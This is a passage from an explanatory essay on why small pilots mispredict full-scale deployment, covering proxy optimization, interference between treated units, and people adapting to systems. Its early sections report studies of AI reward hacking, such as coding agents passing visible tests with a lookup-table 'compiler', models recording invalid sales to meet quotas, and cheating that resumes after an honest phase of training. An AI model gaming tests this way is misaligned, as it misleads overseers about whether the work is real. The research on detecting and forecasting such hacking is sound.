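Giving a coding agent a bigger program to write is the nearest current equivalent to giving an optimizer control of more variables. In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) gave agents 30 programming tasks, ranging from a text parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating system kernel of about 110,000. The agents could see tests that checked each feature separately. Hidden tests checked whether the features worked together, as the instructions required. In a database task, for example, the visible tests covered selecting, joining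 and grouping records one at a time, while the hidden tests combined these operations.

Every model could pass nearly all the visible tests. The gap between visible and hidden scores widened with program size, and its 90th percentile rose by about 27 percentage points for each tenfold increase in size. The worst gap was 21 points for programs under 10,000 lines and 100 points for those over 25,000. But size explained only about a fifth of the variation. A gap also doesn't prove that an agent was gaming the tests, since an agent that tries and fails to fit the parts together gets the same score. Some cases were clearly gaming, including a 2,900-line "compiler" that was a lookup table of the test inputs.

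More capable models had smaller gaps in this study, the opposite of what Pan and colleagues found in traffic. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also found less hacking in larger models, although the best combination of model size and reward design still had a hack rate of 11.9 percent. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) found more hacking in larger models in its training environment, where a model with 1.5 billion parameters ended training with a hack rate of 8 percent and models with 7 or 8 billion reached 45 to 50 percent. One possible explanation is that a more capable model is better at both doing the work properly and finding shortcuts, so whether it hacks more depends on which is easier. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) found that most of the five recent models it tested hacked more often as the tasks got harder, which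 fits this explanation.

The kind of training also makes a difference. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) compared four pairs of models, before and after reinforcement learning that taught them to reason at length. The eight test settings included a sales job in which the model could meet its quota only by recording invalid sales. The training raised the rate of exploitation by 32 to 170 percent, partly because it made the models more competent. Before it, some couldn't get far enough in the harder tasks to cheat. Letting models think for longer raised the overall rate only weakly, and it lowered the rate for every model in at least one setting.

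Sudden shifts occur in current training, at least in experiments designed to permit them. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), only two of eight standard models learned to exploit a flawed score. Others, given some preliminary fine-tuning, began with almost no exploitation but found the exploit within 100 training steps and went on to use it in 80 to 90 percent of attempts. In *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026), models first tried to cheat on programming problems and failed, then solved them honestly from about step 10 to step 25, and then returned to cheating with a method that worked. A test at step 20 would have shown an honest, improving model.

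Such shifts may be more predictable than Pan and colleagues feared. *SimHack* (2026) defines the onset of reward hacking as the first training step at which at least half of the sampled attempts exploit the score. It uses a few reference training runs to forecast the onset in a new run before that run begins. Its forecasts also identified the training problems that contributed most to hacking, and acting on this information delayed the onset in later runs. The method needs reference runs in which the shift can happen, and a city with nine junctions doesn't provide them.

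These experiments all vary the model, its training or its task, but none varies how much of a real system the model controls. They therefore support the mechanism but don't measure its effect in a rollout. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), a review of earlier experiments, concludes that models clearly can exploit their objectives, and that the main uncertainty is whether they would do so under natural conditions.

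### When wider control helps

Wider control can also serve the true objective better. At the junction, the best split is 20 seconds each, which the pilot's limit of 5 seconds ruled out. With a limit of 10 seconds, the optimizer would have chosen exactly that split, even with the flawed proxy. Marklund and colleagues prove a related result that they call "Goldilocks' Law". Under their conditions, a very capable agent with a fixed objective based on outcomes does worse than one that acts at random, but optimizing some proxy by some intermediate amount does better than either. The theorem doesn't identify the right amount for a given system.

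Four of the nine proxies that Pan and colleagues tested did no harm as models grew. In the Atari game, one of these proxies rewarded the plane for surviving while shooting as little as possible. Larger models survived longer and passed more checkpoints, which raised the game's score, the true objective. Another of the four put too little weight on smooth flying, and it lowered the true score when the researchers trained a model for longer. A proxy that is safe under one kind of increase in power can therefore be unsafe under another.

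Whether more options help depends partly on the proxy's errors. Suppose the proxy equals true value plus an error, and the optimizer picks the highest score from an ever larger set of options. The winner will have a high true value, a large error or both. According to *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025), optimization stays useful if extreme true values are more common than extreme errors. If extreme errors are more common, a wider search mostly finds options with large errors, and true value stops improving or falls. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) classifies these outcomes and includes a "benign" case. A small pilot is a poor way to find out which case applies, because it contains few options with extreme true values or extreme errors.

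The most practical remedy is to limit how far the optimizer can depart from behaviour that people already trust. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, start from the observation that designers choose a proxy because it tracks the true objective under ordinary behaviour. When people drive normally, higher average speed does go with shorter commutes. The correlation breaks down when an optimizer creates situations that ordinary driving almost never produces, such as cars parked on a ramp. Laidlaw and colleagues prove a lower bound on the true gain:

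true gain ≥ (1/r) × [proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²)]

Here r is the correlation between the proxy and true objectives under the trusted behaviour, and both gains are measured in standard deviations under that behaviour. χ² (chi-squared divergence) measures how far the new mix of situations and actions has moved from the trusted one. If r is 0.8 and the proxy gain and χ² are both 1, the true gain is at least 0.5. If χ² rises to 4 and the other values stay the same, the bound falls to −0.25, so the formula no longer rules out a loss.

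The researchers tested this by penalizing departures from the trusted behaviour in three of Pan and colleagues' simulations and two other tasks. In traffic, the trusted policy scored −2.28 on the true objective (in thousands, with higher scores better). Optimizing the proxy scored −57.38 without the penalty and −1.15 with it. Training directly on the true objective scored −0.93, so the penalized optimizer achieved about 84 percent of the possible improvement. In the pandemic simulation, the best version of the penalty achieved only about a fifth. These figures may overstate how well the method works in practice, because the researchers report results for the penalty strength that scored best on the true objective, which a city usually can't measure.

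What the limit applies to also matters. A common approach is to keep each action close to what the trusted policy would do. In the diabetes simulation, this failed to improve on the trusted policy because giving slightly less insulin each time eventually took the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range. Limiting the overall mix of situations and actions worked much better. In the city, a rule that no junction may take more than 5 seconds from pedestrians limits only individual actions. The controller could obey it at all 600 junctions and still produce a traffic pattern that has never occurred in the city.

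## What changes when the units treated affect one another?

A system can take the same actions at full scale as in its pilot and still achieve less, because improving the outcome for one unit may worsen it for another. In the traffic signal example, the pilot junctions lengthened delays at neighbouring junctions. Interference like this can make a pilot overstate or understate the benefit of full deployment, or make the worse of two systems look better.

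### Moving bookings from one listing to another

Suppose a travel website has 1,000 similar listings, and visitors make 500 bookings a night, an average of 0.5 per listing. The company pilots a new ranking on 100 of the listings, and it makes a visitor 20 percent more likely to choose a given treated listing than a given untreated one. The number of visitors who want a room stays the same, so the listings still share 500 bookings. If each untreated listing has a weight of 1 and each treated listing a weight of 1.2, the weights add up to 900 + 120 = 1,020.

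Bookings per treated listing = 500 × 1.2 / 1,020 = 0.588

Bookings per untreated listing = 500 × 1 / 1,020 = 0.490

The pilot shows a gain of 20 percent. But when the company applies the new ranking to all 1,000 listings, they all have a weight of 1.2 and each gets 0.5 bookings a night again, so the gain is zero. In the pilot, the 100 treated listings had gained about 9 bookings a night, all of them taken from the other 900. Each untreated listing lost only 0.01 bookings a night, too little for its owner to notice.

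Enlarging the pilot doesn't correct the error:

| Rollout share | Bookings per treated listing | Bookings per untreated listing | Apparent gain | Total bookings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.588 | 0.490 | 20% | 500 |
| 0.5 | 0.545 | 0.455 | 20% | 500 |
| 0.9 | 0.508 | 0.424 | 20% | 500 |
| 1 | 0.500 | none left | none | 500 |

The total correctly measures the effect at every stage, but a small pilot barely changes it, as with the nine junctions. Even if the 20 percent gain had been real, 100 treated listings would have added only 2 percent to the total.

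Most changes do more than move bookings from one listing to another. A better ranking might also persuade some visitors to book who would otherwise have left. Suppose 1,000 people visit each night and half leave without booking under the old ranking, so leaving has the same weight as all 1,000 untreated listings together. If every listing gets the new ranking, the website gets 1,000 × 1,200 / 2,200 = 545 bookings, a real gain of 9 percent, but the pilot still shows 20 percent.

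### The Airbnb experiments

A company can't normally measure this error, because it never sees the pilot and the full deployment under the same conditions. In *Reducing Interference Bias in Online Marketplace Experiments Using Cluster Randomization*, Holtz, Lobel and colleagues (2025) partly overcame this problem at Airbnb by running two kinds of experiment at once and randomly assigning listings to one or the other.

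They first sorted the listings into clusters of up to 1,000, grouping those that people tended to view in the same search session and that therefore probably compete for the same guests. A random quarter of the clusters went into an ordinary A/B test, which randomly assigned each listing a higher or lower booking fee for guests. The rest went into a clustered test, which randomly assigned one fee to all the participating listings in each cluster. A guest comparing similar flats in the ordinary test would see a mixture of fees and could switch to a cheaper flat, while in the clustered test most of the alternatives had the same fee.

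The experiment covered 2.6 million listings over six days in March 2019. The higher fee reduced bookings by 0.345 per listing in the ordinary test and 0.277 in the clustered test. Only the ratio of these figures is meaningful, because the researchers multiplied all bookings by an undisclosed constant to protect Airbnb's data. The difference is about 20 percent of the ordinary estimate, plus or minus 9 percentage points. A 2020 draft of the study had put it at 32.6 percent.

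The published figure is a minimum, and a simple model that Holtz and colleagues use shows why:

Bookings = baseline + β × (1 if the listing is treated, 0 if not) + γ × (share of its competitors that are treated)

Here β is the direct effect of a listing's own fee, and γ is the effect of its competitors' fees. If every listing is treated, the total effect is β + γ. In the ordinary test, treated and untreated listings have about the same share of treated competitors, so γ cancels out and the comparison measures only β, which is −0.345. The clustered test measures β + fγ, where f is the fraction of a listing's competition that comes from its own cluster.

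If the clusters captured all the competition, f would be 1 and the true effect would be −0.277. If they captured half of it, γ would be 0.136 and the true effect would be −0.209, so the ordinary test would have overstated the loss by 65 percent. The researchers could not observe f, but it is below 1 because guests compare listings from different clusters. They cite two earlier studies of online marketplaces in which simple experiments overstated effects by up to 100 percent.

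Holtz and colleagues also considered whether hosts were reacting to one another's prices. This was probably a minor factor, because only 21 percent of hosts had looked at even one other listing in their area in the month before the experiment. The more likely cause is guests choosing between listings.

If so, the error should be larger where guests are scarce than where rooms are. Where rooms are scarce, almost every listing gets booked eventually, and a guest who avoids one listing leaves it free for somebody else. The estimated error fit this pattern: it was 29 percent of the measured effect where guests were scarcer and 12 percent where rooms were, but the difference was not statistically significant.

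The team had already tried the same approach with a milder price change. That experiment also included millions of listings, but it was too small to show whether there was any interference. The error from interference is only a fraction of the effect, and detecting something a fifth as large takes roughly 25 times as much data, even before allowing for the precision lost to clustering. So a company can run an experiment large enough to show that a change works and still not know how much of the result comes from interference.

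Errors of this kind can lead to bad pricing decisions. Johari, Page and Weintraub (2023) analyse A/B tests in which a company varies a price to estimate the effect on profit, and warn of the pitfalls of using the results to set prices. Suppose a 10 percent price rise across a whole marketplace would reduce bookings by 4 percent. Revenue would grow by 5.6 percent (1.10 × 0.96 = 1.056). In a pilot, customers can switch to listings with the old price, so the treated listings might get 12 percent fewer bookings than the untreated ones. Their revenue would then be 3.2 percent lower, and the company would reject a profitable change.

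### When treated units help the others

On Airbnb, β and γ had opposite signs because a higher fee at one listing sent guests to its competitors. In many social settings, they have the same sign. Holtz and colleagues give the example of a vaccination campaign, which might also raise vaccination rates among the friends of the people it reaches. Likewise, a change that leads some users of a social network to post more may prompt their friends to do the same.

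A pilot can understate the benefit when treating one person also helps others. Suppose receiving a letter raises a person's chance of vaccination by 4 percentage points, and having all their friends receive one raises it by another 3. If recipients are chosen at random, people with and without a letter have, on average, the same number of friends who received one, so comparing the two groups shows a gain of 4 points whatever share of people get letters. Sending the letter to everybody would achieve 7. If the campaign needed 5 points to justify its cost, the health service would cancel a worthwhile programme because of the pilot.

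Some benefits hardly exist at a small scale, such as those of a video-call feature that works only if both people have it. If a pilot gives the feature to a random 1 percent of users, a user in the pilot with 50 contacts can call an average of 0.5 of them, whereas at full deployment that user can call all 50. The direct effect of having the feature grows with the share of users who have it, so even a precise measurement at 1 percent is weak evidence of the feature's value at 100 percent.

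Traffic signals can produce both kinds of spillover. A controller that clears its own queue faster may lengthen the queue at the next junction, but if that junction also has a controller, the second controller can time its green light for the arriving cars. Before adjusting a pilot result for interference, engineers need to know whether treated units mainly compete with other units or help them.

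### Algorithms that train on each other's data

Training the old and new algorithms in an A/B test on the same data is enough to cause interference, even if the recommender's users don't compete or know one another. Brennan and colleagues call the resulting error "symbiosis bias".

In a simple version of their model, an algorithm's score is the sum of how well it uses data and how useful the data are. Suppose the new algorithm scores 2 points higher than the old one when both have the same data. Data generated by the old algorithm add 4 points to the score of whichever algorithm trains on them, and data generated by the new one add only 1. In the test, both algorithms train on the same mixture, so the data add equally to both scores and the new algorithm wins by 2 points. After full deployment, the new algorithm trains only on its own data. It gains 2 points for using data better but loses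 3 because the data are worse, so it scores 1 point lower than the old algorithm did before the test.

If the new algorithm generates the more useful data, the error goes the other way, and the difference between the two algorithms looks smaller than it is. That seems to have happened in Brennan and colleagues' field test, where the new algorithm's data led the old one to recommend more recent content too. The benefit went mostly from the new algorithm to the old one, since sharing tastes with treated countries made almost no difference to viewing in countries that already had the new algorithm.

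The evidence comes from comparing each country before and during the experiment. Brennan and colleagues acknowledge that this isn't fully rigorous, because countries with similar tastes might have changed together for some other reason. They also simulated 100 users choosing among 1,000 items, where they could run each algorithm alone to see how it performed. In the worst cases, an ordinary A/B test exaggerated the rate at which users chose items by nearly a factor of ten. The error usually shrank as the algorithm's share of users grew, because it had less of its competitor's data to draw on.

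### How the worse algorithm wins

The most serious errors occur when an algorithm uses shared data that it would never have collected itself. A greedy algorithm, which always picks the option with the best average so far, can then beat a better algorithm in a test. Li and colleagues give the example of a platform that recommends cleaning companies and learns from customers' ratings. Their simulation has two options, one that succeeds 80 percent of the time and another that succeeds 20 percent of the time.

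On its own, the greedy algorithm begins by trying each company once. There is a 4 percent chance (0.2 × 0.2) that the good company's first customer has a bad result and the bad company's first customer has a good one. The good company's average rating is then 0 and the bad company's is 1. Later bad ratings can lower the bad company's average but never to 0, so the algorithm never recommends the good company again. Every later customer then has a 20 percent chance of a good result instead of 80 percent. Averaged over all possible starts, the platform loses at least 0.04 × 0.6 = 0.024 successes per customer, however long it runs.

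When the greedy algorithm shares data with one that explores, the exploring algorithm goes back to the good company, the company's ratings improve, and the greedy algorithm switches to it too. Each time the exploring algorithm sends a customer to the bad company to test it, it loses 0.6 of a success on average, which lowers only its own score.

Li and colleagues show that a greedy algorithm's total loss stays below a fixed limit if the other algorithm picks the best option often enough, and the required number of picks grows only like the logarithm of the running time. Most sensible algorithms pick the best option far more often than that, so a greedy algorithm could look good against many different competitors.

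Sharing data doesn't fix an algorithm that explores too much, because it keeps trying bad options even when the pooled data already show that they are bad. Li and colleagues also simulated algorithms that differed only in how accurate their initial beliefs about the options were. The one with more accurate beliefs still performed better on average, but sharing data made a single test less likely to identify it, because the pooled data quickly corrected the other's mistaken beliefs.

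A company usually doesn't know in advance whether a new algorithm explores too little, so Li and colleagues propose a warning sign for companies that roll one out in steps. Giving more users to a better algorithm should improve the average result across all users, so if the average gets worse as the new algorithm's share grows, the algorithm that appeared to win the test may be the wrong choice.

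In the simulation, the greedy algorithm did better than the exploring one at every rollout share, and the overall result deteriorated sharply only when the greedy algorithm had about 96 percent of the users. A company that expanded it from 1 percent to 10, 50 and 90 percent would have seen nothing wrong before the final step. The simulation was small, and because the greedy algorithm needs so little help from the exploring one, keeping an even smaller share of users on the exploring algorithm might be enough to hide the problem on a large service.

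The overall average also changes for reasons unrelated to the algorithm. Li and colleagues mention that people buy more umbrellas in rainy seasons, and a seasonal change like that could hide a decline or create a false alarm. The rule would also miss the travel website's illusory 20 percent gain, because it responds only to a decline and the total stayed at 500 bookings throughout. A company should also be suspicious when the winning version takes over and the total doesn't improve.

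The theory assumes that all users have the same tastes. If each user had a completely separate model, other people's data would make no difference and this kind of interference would vanish. Most recommenders fall between these two cases. Li and colleagues conjecture that no experimental procedure can correctly rank every pair of algorithms.

### German petrol stations

Some effects appear only when nearly everyone in a market has adopted the same kind of system. In Germany, pricing software that learns from past sales became widely available to petrol stations around 2017. Assad, Clark and colleagues studied its effect on margins (a station's price minus its costs) in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (2024). In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only if all the stations adopted the software.

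The sizes appear in a summary by two members of the team. Clark and Ershov (2023), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, report that adoption raised margins by roughly 15 percent overall. In markets with two or three stations, margins were almost 40 percent higher where all of them had adopted than where none had. (A 2020 draft by Assad and colleagues gave lower figures, including 28 percent for pairs of stations that had both adopted.)

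A pilot at scattered stations would have missed most of this. Suppose all stations are in competing pairs, and margins rise by 40 percent only if both stations in a pair have the software. If a pilot gives it to a random 5 percent of stations, each pilot station has a 5 percent chance of facing a competitor that also has it, so the average gain among pilot stations would be 2 percent. Under full deployment, the average gain would be 40 percent.

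One explanation is that the software removes the reward for cutting prices. Suppose two stations each sell 1,000 litres an hour at a margin of 10 cents, so each earns €100 an hour. If one cuts its price by 2 cents and takes 500 litres of sales from the other, it earns €120 an hour, which is worth doing if the competitor takes a day to respond. But if the competitor's software matches the cut within minutes, both stations go back to selling 1,000 litres, now at a margin of 8 cents, and earn €80 an hour, so neither has a reason to cut first. When only one station has the software, it can still profit by undercutting its slower competitor.

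The stations' behaviour fits this account. Clark and Ershov report that where all the stations had adopted the software, a station became more likely to match a competitor's price cut immediately, but no more likely to follow a price rise. Margins also didn't increase at stations with no local competitors. If the software had raised margins simply by predicting demand better, margins should have risen at those stations too.

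No public record showed which stations used the software, so the researchers inferred it from sudden changes in four measures: how often a station changed its price, how fast it reacted to competitors, and how strongly it responded to oil prices and to the weather. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two of these changed within four weeks. About 20 percent of stations qualified, mostly from the summer of 2017. Because adopters might differ from other stations in ways that also affect margins, the researchers used the share of each brand's stations that had adopted to help isolate the software's effect. This works only if a brand's decision to promote the software affects a station's margin solely through that station's adoption.

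Clark and Ershov say they know of no direct evidence that any of the companies behaved anticompetitively. They also couldn't tell whether competing stations used software from the same supplier. A shared supplier could coordinate prices using data from all its customers. Even without coordination, similar algorithms may weaken competition. *Homogeneous Algorithms Can Reduce Competition in Personalized Pricing* (2025) models companies that set a separate price for each customer, and finds that consumers do worse as the companies' algorithms become more correlated. When customers are very sensitive to price, a company can gain by using less accurate predictions if they bring its prices closer to its competitor's. Trading algorithms that react to one another's orders raise a similar concern about collusion.

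The software raised the petrol stations' margins more than a small pilot would have predicted, which was better for the owners and worse for drivers. A regulator who tested it at one station in each town would probably have found no harm.

### Chargers that start together

Systems can also interfere with one another by doing the same thing at the same time, even if they don't compete or share any data. A smart charger for an electric car can save its owner money by waiting until electricity is cheap. If a typical home charger draws 7 kilowatts, a pilot with 100 of them adds 0.7 megawatts when they all switch on, a negligible load for a national grid. A million chargers following the same rule would add 7 gigawatts at once, as much as several large power stations produce.

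Each charger behaves exactly as it did in the pilot, so testing more chargers one at a time wouldn't reveal the problem. A better optimizer could make it worse, because chargers that identify the cheapest minute more accurately are more likely to choose the same minute.

In the UK, *The Electric Vehicles (Smart Charge Points) Regulations 2021* require chargers to operate with a random delay of up to 600 seconds, set to the nearest second. The regulations define the weekday evening peak as 4pm to 10pm, so without a delay, chargers set to start when the peak ends would all start at 10pm. If a million chargers spread their starts evenly over 600 seconds, demand would rise by about 12 megawatts a second instead of jumping by 7 gigawatts at once. Chargers must also have a remotely adjustable maximum delay and support delays of up to 1,800 seconds, which would slow the rise to about 4 megawatts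 a second.

The delay gives power stations time to respond, but it doesn't reduce the demand once all the cars are charging. By 10.10pm, the million chargers would be drawing 7 gigawatts, and the local cables would have to carry it. A pilot that equipped every house on one street could show whether the cable to that street would overload, but not the effect on the national grid, which depends on how many other streets have the same chargers.

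## What changes when people adapt to the system?

A million smart chargers can overload a grid even if none of their owners change their habits. But when a system affects nearly everybody, people also learn what it rewards and what it ignores, and their behaviour no longer matches what the pilot recorded.

Suppose a bank pilots a new credit score on a random 5 percent of its loan applicants and handles the rest as before. Approval is worth £125 to an applicant, and finding out how the score works takes £20 worth of time. An applicant with a 5 percent chance of facing the new score would gain at most 0.05 × £125 = £6.25 from this knowledge, so nobody bothers to find out. Learning how the score works can be worth the time only if more than 16 percent of applicants face it. At full deployment the knowledge is worth up to £125, and somebody will probably publish a guide that shortens the learning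 time.

Many pilots also end before habits change. *Measuring Consumer Sensitivity to Audio Advertising* (2024) notes that many business experiments run for days or weeks rather than months or years. A short trial mostly records first reactions. People may click on a new button just because it is new (a novelty effect), which makes the pilot look too good. They may also be slow with a better layout until they get used to it, which makes the pilot look too bad.

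A small pilot can measure novelty and learning effects if it runs long enough, because these effects depend on how long each person has used the system. The applicants' response to the credit score depends instead on how many people the system covers, so a 5 percent pilot might not reveal it even after ten years.

### The Lucas critique and Goodhart's law

In the 1970s, governments compared policies using statistical models of the whole economy, fitted to past data. The economist Robert Lucas argued in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976) that these comparisons were invalid. The models' equations describe the decisions of people and companies, whose best decision depends on what they expect the government to do. A new policy therefore changes the equations. Economists call this argument the Lucas critique.

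Lucas accepted that the models forecast well over short periods, partly because people usually adapt slowly. But he argued that this success was no evidence that they could predict the effects of a different policy.

In one of his examples, companies produce more when prices rise faster than they expected, because they mistake general inflation for stronger demand for their own goods. Suppose each percentage point of unexpected inflation raises output by 0.5 percent. If people expect 2 percent inflation and get 6, output rises by 2 percent. If inflation stays at 6 percent, people come to expect it and the gain disappears. Data from years when people expected 2 percent would show a reliable link between inflation and output, but a government couldn't use that link to raise output permanently.

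A temporary policy can also produce more adaptation than a permanent one. Economists had estimated the effect of a tax credit for buying equipment by assuming that companies would expect it to last. But a company that expects the credit to end soon has an extra reason to buy now. Using a 14 percent cost of capital and 15 percent annual depreciation, Lucas calculated that a very brief credit could raise the amount of equipment companies want by about seven times as much as a permanent one. For a credit that is typically off for five years and on for one, the ratio was about 4.5. He thought a more realistic model of delays would make the ratio somewhat smaller. Similarly, shoppers who know that a discount is only a trial may stock up before it ends, and the pilot will then overstate the lasting increase in sales.

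Charles Goodhart made a related observation at a conference in Sydney in 1975. Central banks were trying to control inflation through the money supply, and each targeted the measure of money that had tracked national income most steadily. Many of these relationships between money and income then broke down, and those for the targeted measures seemed to break down most severely. In a paper on Britain's monetary policy after 1971, reprinted as *Problems of Monetary Management* (Goodhart, 1984), he remarked that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" under pressure "for control purposes".

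In a later account, reposted on a blog as *Goodhart's law* (2018), Goodhart calls the remark a throwaway line based on limited observation. The oil shock and a property boom and bust would have disturbed some of the relationships anyway. He adds that the authorities may also adapt, by changing their own behaviour or overlooking manipulation so that they can claim to have met the target.

People now often use "Goodhart's law" for any failure of a proxy, including failures that involve no adaptation. For example, the controller would have taken all the pedestrians' green time even if every driver and pedestrian had behaved as before.

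### Applicants who learn the rule

The bank's problem is an example of strategic classification. Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015) model such problems in *Strategic Classification* as a game between a "Jury" and a "Contestant". The Jury chooses a rule for sorting people. The Contestant learns about the rule and can change their attributes, at a cost, to get a better result. The Jury wants to classify people correctly according to their original attributes.

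Suppose applicants who originally score 50 or more will repay their loans and the others won't. An applicant who knows how the score works can add a point for £10, perhaps by moving money between accounts, without becoming any more likely to repay. If learning the rule costs £20 and getting a loan is worth £125 to the applicant, it is worth learning the rule and buying up to 10 points.

| Cut-off | 5% pilot, where nobody adapts | Full deployment, where everybody adapts |
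|---|---|---|
| 50 | Every decision is correct | The bank also accepts bad applicants who started at 40 to 49 |
| 60 | The bank rejects good applicants at 50 to 59 | Every decision is correct |

If the bank tests both cut-offs in the pilot, it will choose 50, which is wrong for full deployment. A larger sample would only make it more confident in that choice. But the better cut-off requires good applicants who start at 50 to spend £120 to get a loan they should have received anyway.

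With a single score and a known cost per point, the bank could calculate the right cut-off without a pilot. This may not be practical for more complicated rules. Hardt and colleagues found fast algorithms for some types of cost, but showed that the general problem is NP-hard, so no fast method is likely to solve every case. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) proves that, under a standard assumption, even finding a rule that can't be improved by a small change is intractable in the worst case. These results concern the hardest cases, so they don't show that a typical bank would struggle.

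### When a prediction changes the outcome

People can also respond to a system without trying to manipulate it. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call a prediction "performative" if it influences the outcome it predicts. A bank that predicts a high risk of default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. Strategic classification is a special case of their theory.

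Machine learning usually assumes that data come from a fixed distribution D. Perdomo and colleagues replace it with D(θ), the distribution that results from deploying a model with parameters θ. When the data change, companies usually retrain the model. They collect data under the current model, θₜ, and fit the next one to them:

θₜ₊₁ = the θ that minimizes the average of ℓ(z; θ) over data z from D(θₜ)

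Here ℓ is the loss, which measures the model's error on each data point. A model is performatively stable if it is already the best fit to the data that its own deployment produces, so retraining on that data returns the same model.

Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a single stable point under three conditions:

- The loss is strongly convex. It curves upwards by at least a fixed amount, γ, so each set of data has one clear best model.
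- The loss is smooth. Its slope changes by at most β for each unit of change in the parameters or the data.
- People's response is weak enough. If changing θ by one unit shifts the distribution of the data by at most ε units, then ε must be less than γ/β.

The proof shows that each round of retraining multiplies the distance between any two models by at most εβ/γ. If that factor is below 1, the models get closer together each time and end up at the same point. For a model that predicts an average using squared error, γ and β are both 2, so retraining converges if ε is less than 1.

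If any of the three conditions fails, retraining may never settle. In one of Perdomo and colleagues' examples, the outcome is 1 whenever the model predicts less than ½, and 0 otherwise, so the retrained model's predictions alternate between 0 and 1 forever. The same pattern could occur if drivers all switch to whichever road an app predicts will be clear. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey, gives the same three conditions and confirms that retraining is not guaranteed to settle without them.

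Suppose a website is rolling out predictions of the resale price of concert tickets. Without the predictions, the average price would be m = £100. A higher prediction attracts people who buy tickets to resell, which raises the price. If the website predicts θ, the average price becomes m + eθ, where e is 1.5 times the rollout share. Retraining sets the next prediction equal to the latest average price. If the predictions settle, they settle where θ = m + eθ, so θ = m/(1 − e).

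| Rollout share | e | Predictions after three rounds of retraining, starting from £100 | Final prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.075 | £107.50, £108.06, £108.10 | £108 (1.08m) |
| 50% | 0.75 | £175, £231, £273 | £400 (4m) |
| Two-thirds | 1 | £200, £300, £400 | None; it rises by £100 each time |
| 100% | 1.5 | £250, £475, £813 | None; it rises faster and faster |

This example assumes that e is proportional to the rollout share. Perdomo and colleagues' theorem gives the limit on people's response but doesn't predict how the response will grow with deployment. Real ticket prices would also eventually stop rising, because buyers have limited money.

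The website would find it hard to detect the danger during the pilot. At a 5 percent share, raising the prediction by £10 would raise the average price by only 75p, which ordinary changes in ticket prices could hide. Checking the accuracy of the predictions wouldn't help much either. At a 50 percent share, the website eventually predicts £400 and the average price is £400, so the model looks perfectly accurate even though fans pay four times what they would have paid without it.

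*Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems* (2024) points out that Perdomo and colleagues' theory leaves out the case where nobody deploys a model. The theory can compare two deployed models, but it can't define the effect of deploying a model instead of none, which the website would need to know before a rollout.

### Raising the score by changing people

Retraining only fits a model to the data that the previous model produced. An optimizer that accounts for its own influence can sometimes do better by making people easier to predict. Perdomo and colleagues' example of a biased coin, which can stand for a borrower, shows how this works.

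Suppose a bank has two groups of borrowers of equal size. If its predictions had no effect, 70 percent of one group and 30 percent of the other would default. But the bank charges more when it predicts a higher risk, so a group's true default rate rises by 0.2 points for each percentage point the prediction is above 50, and falls by 0.2 points for each point it is below.

Retraining converges to predictions of 75 and 25 percent, which exactly match the default rates that follow. Predictions of 83 and 17 percent would be less accurate estimates of the default rates, because the true rates would then be about 77 and 23 percent. But their average squared error would be lower, 0.183 instead of 0.188, because it is easier to predict who will default when the rates are closer to 0 or 100 percent. The bank would get this lower error because more people in the first group would default.

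This gain is small, but it would be much smaller in a pilot. If the bank's influence is proportional to the rollout share, then at 5 percent each point of prediction moves the default rate by 0.01 points. The gain from steering borrowers is then about 1,000 times smaller than at full deployment, even though the rollout share is only 20 times smaller. An optimizer may therefore behave well in the pilot because changing people would barely improve its objective.

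*Performative Power* (Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner, 2022) defines performative power as a company's ability to change the behaviour of the people who use its system. A company with a lot of this power can profit by steering people towards behaviour that earns it more, while a company with little can do no better than optimize for how people currently behave. In the paper's theoretical model, monopolies have the most performative power, personalization increases it, and competition and outside options reduce it.

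A company can therefore have little performative power in a pilot and much more after a rollout, without changing its software. Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner suggest estimating a lower limit on this power from abrupt differences in how platforms display content. This method would measure the power of a platform that people already use, so it can't directly predict how much a new system will gain.

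### Users who train their recommender

Recommenders learn from what people click, skip and like. People who know this may choose what to click partly to influence what they see next. Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, tested this with a music player they built. They recruited 750 people and analysed the behaviour of 657, after excluding those who had technical problems, failed attention checks or behaved very unusually.

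Each participant listened to music in two five-minute sessions. In the first, they used the player as they would a service like Spotify. Before the second, the researchers told one random group that the algorithm would now give more weight to likes and dislikes, and another that it would give more weight to listening time. They told a third group neither of these things. The player actually chose songs at random throughout, so only the participants' beliefs differed.

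Participants who were told about likes rated an average of 11.7 songs, compared with 6.4 for those told about listening time. The researchers also told a random half of all participants that they would receive personal recommendations at the end. These participants rated 3.6 more songs than the others and skipped 3 more songs within the first five seconds. Among people who used music services more than once a week, those promised recommendations rated 4.7 more songs, compared with 1.5 more among less frequent users. This fits the idea that people adapt more when they have more to gain.

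Participants might have done what they thought the researchers wanted. Cen and colleagues reply that people who were told about listening time rated 3 fewer songs than those who received no information, although their instructions didn't mention ratings. That is good evidence against the objection. But if people were trying to improve their recommendations, the information about the algorithm should have mattered more to those who expected to receive recommendations, and the researchers found no strong sign that it did.

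Afterwards, the researchers asked whether participants ever tried to "talk" to their algorithms or hide things from them. About 47 percent described doing so, 28 percent did not, and the other answers were unclear. These percentages are rough. The researchers had ChatGPT classify the answers ten times, and the 47 percent figure has a standard deviation of 19 points. One participant gave a thumbs-up to a Blink-182 song they hated because they wanted to hear similar bands. Others used private browsing or kept several accounts.

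Pilots of recommenders are harder to interpret when users adapt to the system. Cen and colleagues describe a platform that tests a new algorithm and gets more likes. Users may prefer the new recommendations, or they may enjoy them less and be pressing the like button more often to get different ones.

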